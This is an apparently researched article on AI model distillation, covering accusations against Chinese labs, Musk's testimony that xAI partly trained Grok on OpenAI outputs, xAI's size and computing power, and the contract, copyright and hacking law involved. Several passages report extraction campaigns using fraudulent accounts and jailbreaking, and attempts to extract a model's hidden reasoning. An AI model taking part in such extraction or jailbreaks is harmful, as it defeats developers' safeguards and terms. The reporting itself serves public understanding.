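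The Commerce Ministry denied the accusation and defended the practice in the same statement. Its defence is close to Musk's, but it does not distinguish distillation in general, which Anthropic itself calls legitimate, from the secret use of a rival's model, which is what the Americans complained about.

At least one large Chinese developer, however, reportedly banned the practice. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is said to have barred its researchers in 2023 from distilling rivals' models. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, accepted that this would slow its progress. ByteDance does not appear among the companies that Anthropic or the agencies accused. Some researchers may not have obeyed the ban, but it is the best evidence against the claim that *all* AI companies distil one another's models. It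 also suggests that Zhang expected his researchers to be tempted to do so.

### American companies

There is much less evidence about American companies. TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* that tech workers assume these companies distil one another's models. Their assumption deserves some weight, since engineers often move between the companies and know how they work. But it is still hearsay, and we can't tell from it whether a company copied a few examples into a training set or ran a campaign of millions of requests.

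The lack of detailed accusations against American companies is weak evidence that they don't distil one another's models. Anthropic can treat any Chinese lab's use of Claude as suspicious because it doesn't sell to them. An American rival can often buy access openly, and its requests for training data may look much like its requests for tests or coding help. Politics probably matters too, since Anthropic used its February findings to argue for American limits on chip exports to China, and accusing a company in California would not have helped that argument. A developer that had trained on its rivals' outputs would also have good reason to avoid a public quarrel about it. But accusations would also be scarce if the practice were rare.

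In August 2025, Anthropic blocked OpenAI from its Claude coding models, alleging a breach of its terms of service, and it later stopped xAI from using its models for coding as well, WIRED reports. These disputes are not evidence of distillation. WIRED does not say that Anthropic accused either company of training on Claude's answers, and it gives no reason for the xAI block. Anthropic may well forbid rivals from using Claude to write software for competing products, but this use is not distillation unless someone puts Claude's text into another model's training data.

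The cut-off shows that xAI had been relying on Claude as well as on OpenAI's models. That makes Musk's account of an industry where everyone uses everyone else's AI more believable, at least for engineering work. It may also explain his caution when Savitt asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology "in any way", since a company whose engineers use rivals' models every day could hardly say no.

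If most of the accusations are correct, leading Chinese developers do generally distil other companies' models, although ByteDance is a likely exception. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the published counts don't show how common the practice is among China's many smaller developers. For American companies, Musk's testimony establishes one case, Phi-4 is another, probably with permission, and it would be surprising if there were no more. But no published evidence supports the claim that nearly all American companies do it.

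The practice may also be changing quickly. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. If other companies achieve something similar, distillation may no longer be the general practice it was in 2025.

### The dispute over fairness

Many people found the companies' complaints hard to sympathise with. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that, after Anthropic's February announcement, critics pointed out that it had been accused of taking other people's work itself. In September 2025 the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded the books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. It also faced a separate case over collecting material from Reddit.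 TechCrunch noted the irony of the leading labs' objections, given how they had gathered their own data.

Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, goes further. He thinks distillation is common and should count as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying of protected work without permission. His view is consistent with AI developers' own defence of training on books and websites as fair use. It is difficult to see why a chatbot's answers should have more protection than a novel, especially since many of those answers draw on what the chatbot learned from other people's writing.

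The comparison doesn't settle whether distillation is acceptable. If Anthropic wronged the authors, that doesn't justify another company wronging Anthropic. Fair use is also a defence against claims of copyright infringement, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic complain mainly about broken contracts and, in Anthropic's case, fraudulent accounts. Still, both the authors' case and Anthropic's complaint are partly about how a company obtained its training material, whether books or Claude's answers, and this makes it harder for Anthropic to present itself simply as the victim of a theft.

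The developers' first argument is that they pay for the research and computing while distillers share the benefit. In its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic called this a "massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", according to Lawfare. If rivals can always catch up cheaply, companies may have less reason to pay for the next advance. How much distillation explains China's progress is uncertain. The Brookings Institution, as Just Security reports, has suggested that large-scale distillation may partly account for how Chinese labs come close to American performance with far less computing power. Like Musk's answer, that suggestion doesn't specify how much "partly" means, and DeepSeek's published work on reinforcement learning shows that Chinese labs also make advances of their own.

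Their second argument is that distilled models can be unsafe. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse help with things like biological weapons, and it says a distilled model is unlikely to inherit these refusals. It also reports from its own research that a model distilled from a leading one can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges hardly mention those subjects, because better reasoning helps across subjects. OpenAI's memo made a similar point about biology and chemistry. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* supports the claim about refusals, since it found that they transferred weakly, but it used artificially planted refusals and did not test a real company's safety training.

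The risk also depends on whether the second developer adds its own safeguards, which it can do with a distilled model or fail to do with one it trained without a rival's help. Distillation is a real concern because it gets a careless developer to a dangerous ability sooner, but the carelessness is the larger part of the problem.

xAI stood on both sides of this dispute. In written testimony for a House committee hearing on 16 April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed it with Google and Anthropic among the American companies that had accused Chinese firms of distilling their models in violation of their terms. Musk gave his answer in Oakland two weeks later. The safety argument may apply less to xAI than to a Chinese developer that releases its models for anyone to download, but the argument about investment applies equally to both.

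## Was xAI a company of a few hundred employees?

xAI probably had a few hundred employees if the count covers only the researchers and engineers who built Grok. On 30 April 2026, later on the day he answered "Partly", Musk told the court that xAI was much smaller than its competitors and had a few hundred employees. Reports of departures from the company suggest a Grok team of about that size. But other people worked on Grok too, and the number of staff is a poor measure of xAI's resources. By then its computers could draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces, and SpaceX was spending more on AI than on rockets and satellites combined.

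### The ranking, and who asked for it

According to *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*, Musk was asked about his claim in the summer of 2025 that xAI would soon be far beyond any company except Google. In response, he ranked Anthropic first among the world's leading AI developers, followed by OpenAI, Google and the Chinese open-weight models, and described xAI as a much smaller company. The article's phrase "just a few hundred employees" is the reporter's paraphrase, so Musk may have been more exact or vaguer in court.

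The article doesn't name the questioner. In their live notes, Lopatto and Robertson report that Musk gave the same ranking in the same order when Molo, his own lawyer, questioned him after a break. They add that he called xAI the smallest of the AI players. This fits the order of events, since Molo questioned him after the distillation question.

It is less certain that Molo also raised the 2025 claim, which the live notes don't mention. Savitt had more reason to confront Musk with an old boast, and he could question him again after Molo finished, so Musk may have given his ranking twice. But lawyers sometimes raise an awkward statement themselves so their client can explain it before the other side uses it.

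In 2025 Musk expected xAI to pull far ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI. Less than a year later, when asked, he named those two companies as the leaders.

### Who counts as an employee

Musk's figure is most plausible if it counts only the people who design and train the models. The Information's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok left after SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, some because they were laid off or fired. That would be at least a sixth of a team of 300, or at least a tenth of a team of 500. Losses on that scale would justify the word "exodus", while the same number of departures from a team of several thousand would hardly be news. This is only a rough check, because the article's figure covers only departures.

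The team had been shrinking for months before Musk testified. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two co-founders and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks early in the year. By mid-March, nine of the 11 people who had founded xAI with Musk had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). The last two co-founders later left too. eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* attributes the departures to very heavy workloads, a requirement to work in the office and generous offers from rivals. Musk's explanation was that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones.

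Counting several other groups could bring the total well above a few hundred, such as the "AI Tutors" and contractors who supplied some of Grok's training material. A developer may employ such people directly or through another firm, so two people could honestly count the same workforce and get very different totals. eWeek reports that Musk also brought in executives from Tesla and SpaceX to fill gaps at xAI, including Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software. People on loan from another company may never appear in xAI's headcount.

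X, formerly Twitter, had merged with xAI before SpaceX bought them both. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 20 May to sell shares to the public, reports on X and Grok together as the company's "AI" business. That business recorded $1.06 billion in share-based pay for 2025. Divided among 500 people, this would be more than $2 million each, on top of their salaries. AI companies pay some researchers that much, but such a high average suggests that more than 500 people shared the money.

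Musk was talking about xAI, so he did not have to count X's staff or SpaceX's rocket engineers. But he was also comparing xAI with its competitors, and a fair comparison would leave out the same kinds of workers at OpenAI and Anthropic. As reported, he gave a headcount only for xAI.

### Money and machines

Headcount is an odd way to measure an AI developer, because a model's quality depends heavily on computing power, and a small staff can run a very large data centre. Measured by computing power, xAI was among the largest AI developers. SpaceX told investors that its two facilities, Colossus and Colossus II, together provided about 1.0 gigawatt of computing power, and that it was the first company to run a single training cluster that large. It had brought the first part of Colossus into use in 122 days.

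The growth was very fast. These figures are for SpaceX's whole AI business, including X. Capital spending is spending on long-lasting assets such as chips and buildings, and the power figures are the amount of electricity the computers are rated to draw.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $0.5 billion | $5.6 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
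| Computing power at the end of the period | 0 gigawatts | 0.3 gigawatts | 0.8 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |

The $12.7 billion for 2025 was 61% of what SpaceX invested that year, and the share rose to 76% in the first quarter of 2026. The AI business also lost $6.4 billion from its operations in 2025, more than a small company could survive without a very rich owner.

xAI's price was large too, if not by the standards of its rivals. Bloomberg reported that the February deal valued xAI at about $250 billion, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. That is a little under 30% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI around the time of the trial. The $250 billion deserves some caution, because Musk ran both the buyer and the seller and SpaceX paid in its own shares. No outside bidder tested the price.

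"Small" best describes xAI in terms of revenue. X and xAI together brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone used to make in a quarter, as Axios notes in *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). That total includes X's advertising, so Grok can account for only part of it. SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features, but many of them presumably used Grok inside X without paying for it.

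So Musk was describing a company with a modest research staff and modest sales, but it had built one of the world's largest collections of AI computers. Jurors who heard only about the few hundred employees would have imagined a quite different company.

### How the description helped Musk in court

OpenAI portrayed the lawsuit as an attack by a competitor, which was less convincing if xAI ranked behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a group of Chinese developers. This may be why Molo was content to have Musk go through the list.

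This defence has a weakness, because Musk's motive depends on what he believed when he sued and while he kept the case going, not on xAI's position when he testified. He filed the federal suit in August 2024, a year in which the AI business spent $5.6 billion on things like chips and buildings. The following summer, with the suit under way, he predicted that xAI would soon be far ahead of OpenAI. If he believed that, he surely regarded the two companies as rivals, however few people worked at xAI.

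Still, Musk's low opinion of xAI predated his testimony. Seven weeks earlier, he wrote on X that it "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up", as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported. Around the same time, xAI reportedly paused Macrohard, its project to build an AI agent that could do any office worker's job, when the project's leader left. Musk said he and a colleague were reviewing old job applications to find good candidates xAI had rejected. These admissions are more believable because they were embarrassing to make shortly before selling shares.

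Three weeks after the testimony, SpaceX told investors that Grok was "one of the world's most advanced frontier models" and claimed a leading position in AI computing. This is strictly compatible with what Musk told the court, because the fifth-best model in the world is still one of the most advanced. SpaceX also warned in the same document that its AI business was at a relatively early stage and faced well-funded competitors. But the choice of facts plainly depended on the audience, since the jury heard about the size of xAI's staff while investors read about its gigawatt of computing capacity.

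### Does being small explain distillation?

In the accounts of the trial, Musk never gives xAI's size as a reason for training on OpenAI's models. Readers might still infer a link, because distillation is cheap and small companies have the most need to save money.

The explanation depends on when xAI distilled OpenAI's models, and Musk didn't say. In 2023 xAI was a new company, and the table shows no measurable computing power of its own. It would have had to rent computers, and it lacked OpenAI's years of experience. TechCrunch's reporter was referring to this period when writing that it was no surprise xAI would try to learn from the company then leading the field. If Musk's "Partly" refers to the first versions of Grok, xAI's small size is a reasonable explanation.

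A shortage of computing power is a much weaker excuse for copying a rival in 2025 or 2026. By then xAI had so much that SpaceX could rent some of it out. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use part of Colossus and Colossus II until May 2029 for $1.25 billion a month, with lower payments at first. It told investors that such deals earned money from "unused compute capacity".

A shortage of people is a better excuse for those years. A lab needs people to write example answers, grade the model's attempts and work out which training methods succeed. A rival's model can do much of the first two jobs. A lab that was losing its senior researchers could have gained more from this help than from another hall of chips. The argument is plausible, but no one at xAI is on record as making it.

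The wider record of distillation also suggests that size is not the main cause. Anthropic accused Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, of by far the most exchanges with Claude. The accused developers were all behind the American leaders, as was xAI. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, says former employees spoke of a sense of being "stuck in the catch-up phase". A company that wants to catch up has a reason to study the leader's answers, whatever its size.

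### xAI's standing since the trial

Musk has continued to rank Anthropic first. On 9 July 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) quoted him as saying "I was clearly wrong" and that no other company had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. By then Anthropic was paying SpaceX more than a billion dollars a month, so Musk had a commercial reason to praise it. But he had already ranked Anthropic first in April, before SpaceX signed the contract.

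That same week xAI took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Its main response to falling behind was to buy Cursor, which makes a coding tool. SpaceX obtained the right to acquire the company in April, at a value of $60 billion, and completed the purchase on 15 August. It expected the records of programmers' work in Cursor to improve Grok's training. SpaceX also needed a product that programmers liked. xAI's own staff often used Claude for coding instead of Grok, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Pearl (2026) in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*.

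Musk first spoke to Cursor's employees at about the time the deal closed. Pearl relays an account by The Information, based on five unnamed insiders, in which Musk said that Tesla and SpaceX dominated their industries while xAI had "fallen behind", and that he wasn't used to losing. He was trying to motivate new staff, so he may have exaggerated how far xAI had to go. But the jury's service had ended three months earlier, and his assessment was still much the same as the one he had given under oath.

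The purchase also meant that the AI business could no longer be described as a few hundred people with little money behind them. Cursor brought its own workforce, which was growing in August even though 45 people had left since April. The purchase price was nearly five times what SpaceX's AI business had invested in all of 2025.

The computers built for Grok have become a large business in themselves. Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter in monthly fees, more than four times what X and xAI together took in at the start of 2026. In November, IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reported, citing Anthropic's financial filings, that Anthropic's agreements for SpaceX's computing capacity could be worth up to $120.5 billion.

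## Was xAI allowed to train on OpenAI's outputs?

OpenAI's terms did not allow it. Since March 2023 at the latest, OpenAI has forbidden customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Grok competes with ChatGPT. If xAI collected those outputs as a customer, it probably broke a contract. Whether OpenAI could win a lawsuit is much less certain, because a court might refuse to enforce the ban and OpenAI would have to prove what the breach cost it. *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* noted that distillation may violate a company's terms of service without being clearly illegal.

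### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), dated 14 March 2023, already contained the ban before xAI had released a model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), dated 11 December 2024, still contained it. Companies that build on OpenAI's models usually accept separate business contracts, and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* and *Business Terms* both contain much the same rule.

| Contract | What customers may not do with output | A related ban |
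|---|---|---|
| Terms of use, March 2023 | "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Automated extraction, except as the API permits |
| Terms of use, December 2024 | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Automated extraction |
| Services agreement | Develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, "except for a Permitted Exception" | Reverse engineering |
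| Business terms | Develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | "model extraction or stealing attacks" |

If xAI had a business contract, its lawyers would look closely at the exceptions to the ban. But an exception that let a rival train its main chatbot on ChatGPT's answers would defeat its purpose.

"Develop" is a broader word than "train". If a company has ChatGPT grade answers from the company's own chatbot, then trains on the best ones, it is plainly developing a model with ChatGPT's output. Even comparing the two chatbots might count as development if engineers use the results to decide what to change. Musk's remark that companies use other AIs to "validate" their own therefore doesn't clearly show that xAI's use was allowed. OpenAI would have a weaker case over comparisons, though, since AI developers routinely publish them.

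OpenAI's rule is typical of the industry. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, set out the terms of eight developers, including Google and Anthropic, and found similar limits in all of them. Some of these limits go further than OpenAI's. Microsoft barred customers from using data from its AI services to improve any other AI service, even indirectly, and Cohere's policy for one open-weight model expressly covered commercial benchmarking. Meta, by contrast, dropped its ban on using Llama's output to improve other language models in July 2024.

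xAI evidently has a rule of this kind too, since it had accused Chinese firms of breaking its terms by distilling its models, according to Mahmood's testimony to Congress. If xAI argued that OpenAI's ban was unenforceable, it would be undermining its own.

### Did xAI accept the terms?

A contract binds only those who agree to it. American courts generally enforce terms of use when a customer clicks to accept them, and often when a site displays them clearly enough. Henderson and Lemley consider this standard easy to meet, and most large AI companies now meet it.

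A lawsuit brought by another of Musk's companies suggests that xAI could not easily deny having agreed to OpenAI's terms. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells website data, for breaking X's rule against scraping. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed X's claims in May 2024 in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, but found that a contract existed. Bright Data said it had closed its X account, but Alsup held that this made no difference because Bright Data was a sophisticated company that knew the terms and kept using the site.

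xAI is at least as sophisticated, and it could hardly claim ignorance of OpenAI's policies after December 2023, when Grok was citing one of them to its users. OpenAI's 2023 terms also require anyone who uses its services on behalf of a company to have the authority to accept the terms for it. An engineer who typed questions into ChatGPT for work may therefore have committed xAI as well.

The position is different if xAI got the text from somebody else. A person who finds ChatGPT's answers on a public website has made no promise to OpenAI, and Henderson and Lemley point out that OpenAI's contract doesn't bind people just because they have the text. OpenAI might have a claim against whoever collected the answers for xAI, but even that is doubtful if the person only shared them, which OpenAI generally allows. So if xAI accidentally picked up ChatGPT's text from the web, as it said in 2023, that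 was probably not a breach.

### Proving the loss

California law governs OpenAI's terms. As Alsup set out in the *Bright Data* order, a company suing for breach under that law must show that there was a contract, that it met its own obligations or had an excuse for not doing so, that the other side broke the contract, and that it suffered damage as a result. A court may award a token sum where there is no measurable loss, but that would hardly justify the effort of suing.

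OpenAI's loss would be hard to measure. If xAI paid for its API requests, OpenAI earned money from them, so its main complaint would be that the answers made Grok a better competitor. OpenAI would then have to separate the customers Grok won because of OpenAI's text from those it won through xAI's own research, its computing power or its place inside X. Henderson and Lemley expect damages in such cases to be difficult to establish and too small to protect a developer.

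OpenAI could instead claim the fee it would have charged for permission to train. Alsup later found a similar theory plausible when X argued that Bright Data's customers would otherwise have paid for X's API. But OpenAI doesn't normally sell rivals this permission, so there is no obvious price.

OpenAI could also ask for an injunction, an order to stop. In the 2023 terms, customers acknowledge that a breach "may cause irreparable harm" to OpenAI, and courts usually look for such harm before granting an injunction. But an order against future training would not affect models xAI had already trained, and a judge might well think it excessive to withdraw Grok from sale over a small part of its training data.

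OpenAI still has time to sue. California allows four years for claims on a written contract, and Musk launched xAI in 2023, so the deadline for even its earliest possible breach would not pass until 2027. OpenAI also doesn't lose its rights by waiting within that period, because under the 2023 terms a delay in acting is not a waiver.

The public might never hear of such a dispute. Under the 2023 terms, the parties must first try for 60 days to settle informally and then take most claims to a single private arbitrator, unless the customer opted out within 30 days of agreeing to the terms. OpenAI can still go to court for an injunction against unauthorised use. A business contract may set different rules.

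### The copyright argument against the ban

xAI's best defence would come from copyright law, although OpenAI would be suing over a contract. Contracts depend on state law and copyright on federal law, and federal law prevails where they conflict, a principle called preemption. Text that no one owns under copyright is normally free for anyone to copy. xAI could argue that OpenAI can't use its terms to take that freedom away from millions of customers.

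Courts disagree about whether copyright law overrides contracts that restrict copying. The Copyright Act overrides rights under state law that are equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that contract rights aren't equivalent, because a contract binds only the two parties. Henderson and Lemley report that many courts still follow that decision. The federal appeals court in New York took another view in 2022, after Genius, a website where fans write out song lyrics, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that the Act overrode its contract claim because the claim was an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley regard that case as almost identical to distillation.

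Alsup's ruling against X is important because California belongs to a third federal circuit, where the law is less settled. He asked whether enforcing X's contractual rights would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve, rather than whether those rights were equivalent to copyright. X did not own its users' posts, yet it wanted to decide who could copy them. Alsup found that this interfered with the users' rights, prevented copying that the law permits as fair use, and restricted the use of facts that Congress had left free. According to Courthouse News, he said that X would be giving itself "de facto copyright ownership" of material that copyright doesn't cover.

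Henderson and Lemley think bans on competing models fail on all these grounds. OpenAI tells customers they own the output but restricts what they can do with it. It defends its own training on other people's writing as fair use, but its terms would deny competitors the same defence. If their analysis is right, xAI could defeat OpenAI's ban with the argument that defeated X, which has since merged with xAI.

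There are good reasons to doubt it would be so easy. Alsup is a trial judge, so other judges don't have to follow him. The law firm Skadden (2024) said his decision was arguably a significant departure from many years of case law. Even Guy Rub, a legal scholar, who welcomed the decision in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For* on Eric Goldman's blog, called Alsup's approach a smart way to avoid many Ninth Circuit decisions that had let contract claims stand. The Ninth Circuit is the appeals court above Alsup.

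The facts also differ, because Bright Data copied posts that anyone could see without logging in, whereas a developer who wants hundreds of thousands of answers from OpenAI will normally need an account. Alsup also said he was not dealing with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. An individual agreement with OpenAI would therefore be a serious weakness in xAI's defence, while clicking through the standard terms would leave xAI much closer to Bright Data's position.

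xAI could also attack the ban as a restraint on competition. Henderson and Lemley note that courts are more suspicious of a company that offers access on condition that the customer doesn't compete than of one that simply refuses to deal. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit go ahead that accused LinkedIn of giving better API access to companies that promised not to compete with it. But xAI would probably have to show that OpenAI's ban harmed competition in general, which is difficult in a market where Anthropic and Google build models just as good.

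### Copyright and trade secrets

OpenAI would have little chance of winning a copyright infringement claim. American copyright protects only human authorship, and ChatGPT's answers mostly have no human author, except where they repeat what a person wrote. Henderson and Lemley conclude that models' outputs are largely uncopyrightable. They also doubt that copyright protects a model's parameters, which a distiller doesn't copy anyway.

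Even if an answer were protected by copyright, the 2023 terms assign OpenAI's interest in the output to the customer, "subject to your compliance" with the terms. OpenAI could argue that a customer who breaks the ban never receives those rights, but this would only preserve whatever rights OpenAI had to begin with, and it probably had none. xAI could also argue that training on the text is fair use, as OpenAI does when authors sue it.

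A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Ordinary ChatGPT answers hardly qualify, because OpenAI sells them to the public and its 2023 terms let customers publish them. Trade-secret law also expressly allows reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a product works by studying it. Henderson and Lemley are unsure whether training on outputs counts as reverse engineering in the usual sense, and courts are divided on whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering.

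OpenAI would have a better argument about the reasoning it hides from customers. A company that tricked a model into revealing that reasoning could have obtained a real secret by improper means. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of extracting Claude's reasoning, and in September 2026 OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of trying to do the same to its models. No report of Musk's testimony suggests that xAI did this.

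xAI has itself discovered how much a trade-secret claim requires. In September 2025 it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired its employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026. The complaint, she wrote, "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight xAI employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

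xAI tried again, and Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, to reveal confidential information about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Lin thought it would be "futile" to let xAI amend its complaint again. xAI has since appealed.

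The case shows that a company suing over a trade secret must connect the defendant itself to the secret, and that the defendant's employing someone who knew it isn't enough. OpenAI would find this easier in a case about distillation, because a company that distils a model asks the questions itself and knows whose model is answering. OpenAI would have more trouble showing secrecy, because it would be complaining about answers it had sold, whereas xAI's source code was at least plausibly secret.

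### False and blocked accounts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to people who get into a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A paying customer has authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to obtain information doesn't break this law by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. An xAI engineer who used a valid account to collect training data would probably have broken OpenAI's terms but not the hacking law.

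False or blocked accounts change this. In his first order, Alsup wrote that a company could be committing fraud under California's law on unfair business practices if it lost its account for harmful activity, was told never to return, and came back under another account to continue.

X then rewrote its complaint along these lines, alleging that Bright Data relied on fake accounts, changed its internet addresses constantly and returned after X had blocked it. X also said that scrapers forced it to buy 10% to 20% more server capacity, at a cost of over $100 million a year. In November 2024, Alsup issued a second order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). He let X pursue its claims about improper access, including trespass and breach of contract, but still refused to revive the claims about copying and selling the data.

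Alsup was deciding only whether X's allegations were plausible. X added claims under the federal hacking law and its Californian equivalent, but Bright Data had not yet contested them, so the order is weak evidence that such claims would succeed.

The distinction counts against the Chinese developers accused of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, but it matters much less for xAI. There is no public evidence that xAI disguised its accounts or that OpenAI had blocked it. If xAI paid the normal price for its requests, OpenAI could hardly complain about the load on its servers.

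### Musk's answer as evidence

OpenAI could use Musk's testimony if it sued xAI. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the current trial and offered to prove that what it says is true. But under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an opposing party's own statement isn't hearsay.

xAI was not a party to Musk's lawsuit, and he was not testifying on its behalf. This shouldn't matter, because the rule also covers statements by a company's agent or employee on a matter within the scope of that role, provided the person still holds it at the time. Musk was in charge of xAI on 30 April, and the way xAI trains its models is certainly within the scope of running it. OpenAI could therefore offer the official transcript against the company.

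Even if a court admitted Musk's statement as evidence, xAI could contradict it with testimony from engineers who knew more about the training than he did. It could also ask the court to consider "Partly" alongside the rest of the exchange, including his remark about validation.

Musk's answer of "partly" doesn't prove a breach or show what OpenAI lost, even if it is true. He named no model, date or source, so the answer doesn't establish that xAI obtained the text as a customer under terms that contained the ban. It would also be true if xAI had trained on conversations that other people posted online, or had distilled one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which developers can use without accepting ChatGPT's terms.

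Musk's answer would help OpenAI most at the start of a lawsuit. A complaint has to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and sworn testimony from the man who runs xAI would do that much better than the list of departing employees with which xAI began its own case. If the case got past that stage, OpenAI could demand xAI's training records and compare them with its own logs of who had used its models and what they had asked.

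### What OpenAI has done about it

OpenAI does not appear to have sued xAI over distillation or closed xAI's accounts since the testimony. It did not respond to requests for comment, according to the news summary site NeuronFeed. It may have acted privately, since a company can block an account or start arbitration without announcing it.

Its silence is typical of the industry. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no developer had sued to enforce terms like these, although some had suspended accounts. Stanford researchers had openly trained a model, Alpaca, on the output of an OpenAI model. A news report had also alleged that a prominent researcher left Google because it was training on text from ChatGPT, which Google denied.

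Henderson and Lemley suspect that AI companies have their own reasons not to sue. The companies gather training data from websites whose terms may forbid it, which makes them unsympathetic plaintiffs. A judge might use the case to extend Alsup's reasoning, making the ban unenforceable against anyone. A ruling that upheld the ban could be just as awkward for OpenAI, because website owners could cite it in lawsuits over OpenAI's own scraping. Suing xAI would also risk years of demands for OpenAI's internal documents from an opponent who had just taken its leaders to trial.

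### Government and industry measures

The American government's response to distillation has focused on foreign companies. On 23 April 2026, a week before Musk testified, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum to the heads of government departments. In it, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), these campaigns relied on proxy accounts and jailbreaking.

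Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) lists the memo's four commitments: the government will share what it knows about foreign campaigns with American AI companies, help those companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these commitments changes the law. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) argued that the memo still needed specific ways to hold distillers accountable and should address their access to advanced chips.

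Congress has considered a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It was introduced on 15 April, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, and passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee a week later. Under the bill, according to Just Security, the government would have 180 days to identify the entities responsible for extraction attacks and would publish a list of them. It would then decide whether to restrict American exports to them, and the president could freeze their assets. The bill targets "entities of concern" and the countries they operate from, so it isn't aimed at a Californian company with an OpenAI account.

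When Just Security published its analysis, the bill still needed approval from the full House, the Senate and the president, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. The warning three American security agencies issued in September 2026 also named only Chinese companies.

This focus is easier to justify as foreign policy than as a principle about distillation. The government is worried that China's military could benefit, and export controls are not designed for disputes between two American companies. American developers can already enforce their contracts against each other in American courts, at least in theory. Still, if training on a rival's outputs without permission is theft when DeepSeek does it, as the bill's title implies, it is hard to see why it should be an ordinary business disagreement when xAI does it.

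AI companies could in principle catch an American distiller themselves, since a burst of suspicious requests looks much the same wherever the customer is based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange some information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. But Just Security, citing Bloomberg, reports that they share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement, which reassured companies that they could exchange information about cyberattacks.

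Such guidance would probably help least in a case like xAI's. When three leading developers warn each other about a fraudulent foreign network, they are defending themselves. They would look much more like a cartel if they agreed to shut out a smaller American competitor, whatever it had done with their models' answers.

The rule that most directly affects xAI is California's training-data disclosure law, which applies to American developers but doesn't forbid distillation. A federal court refused to block the law, and in May 2026, about two weeks after Musk's testimony, xAI called that decision "flawed from top to bottom" and asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn it (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Even if xAI loses, it will have to publish only a high-level summary of its training data, which need not reveal how much of Grok's training text came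 from OpenAI.
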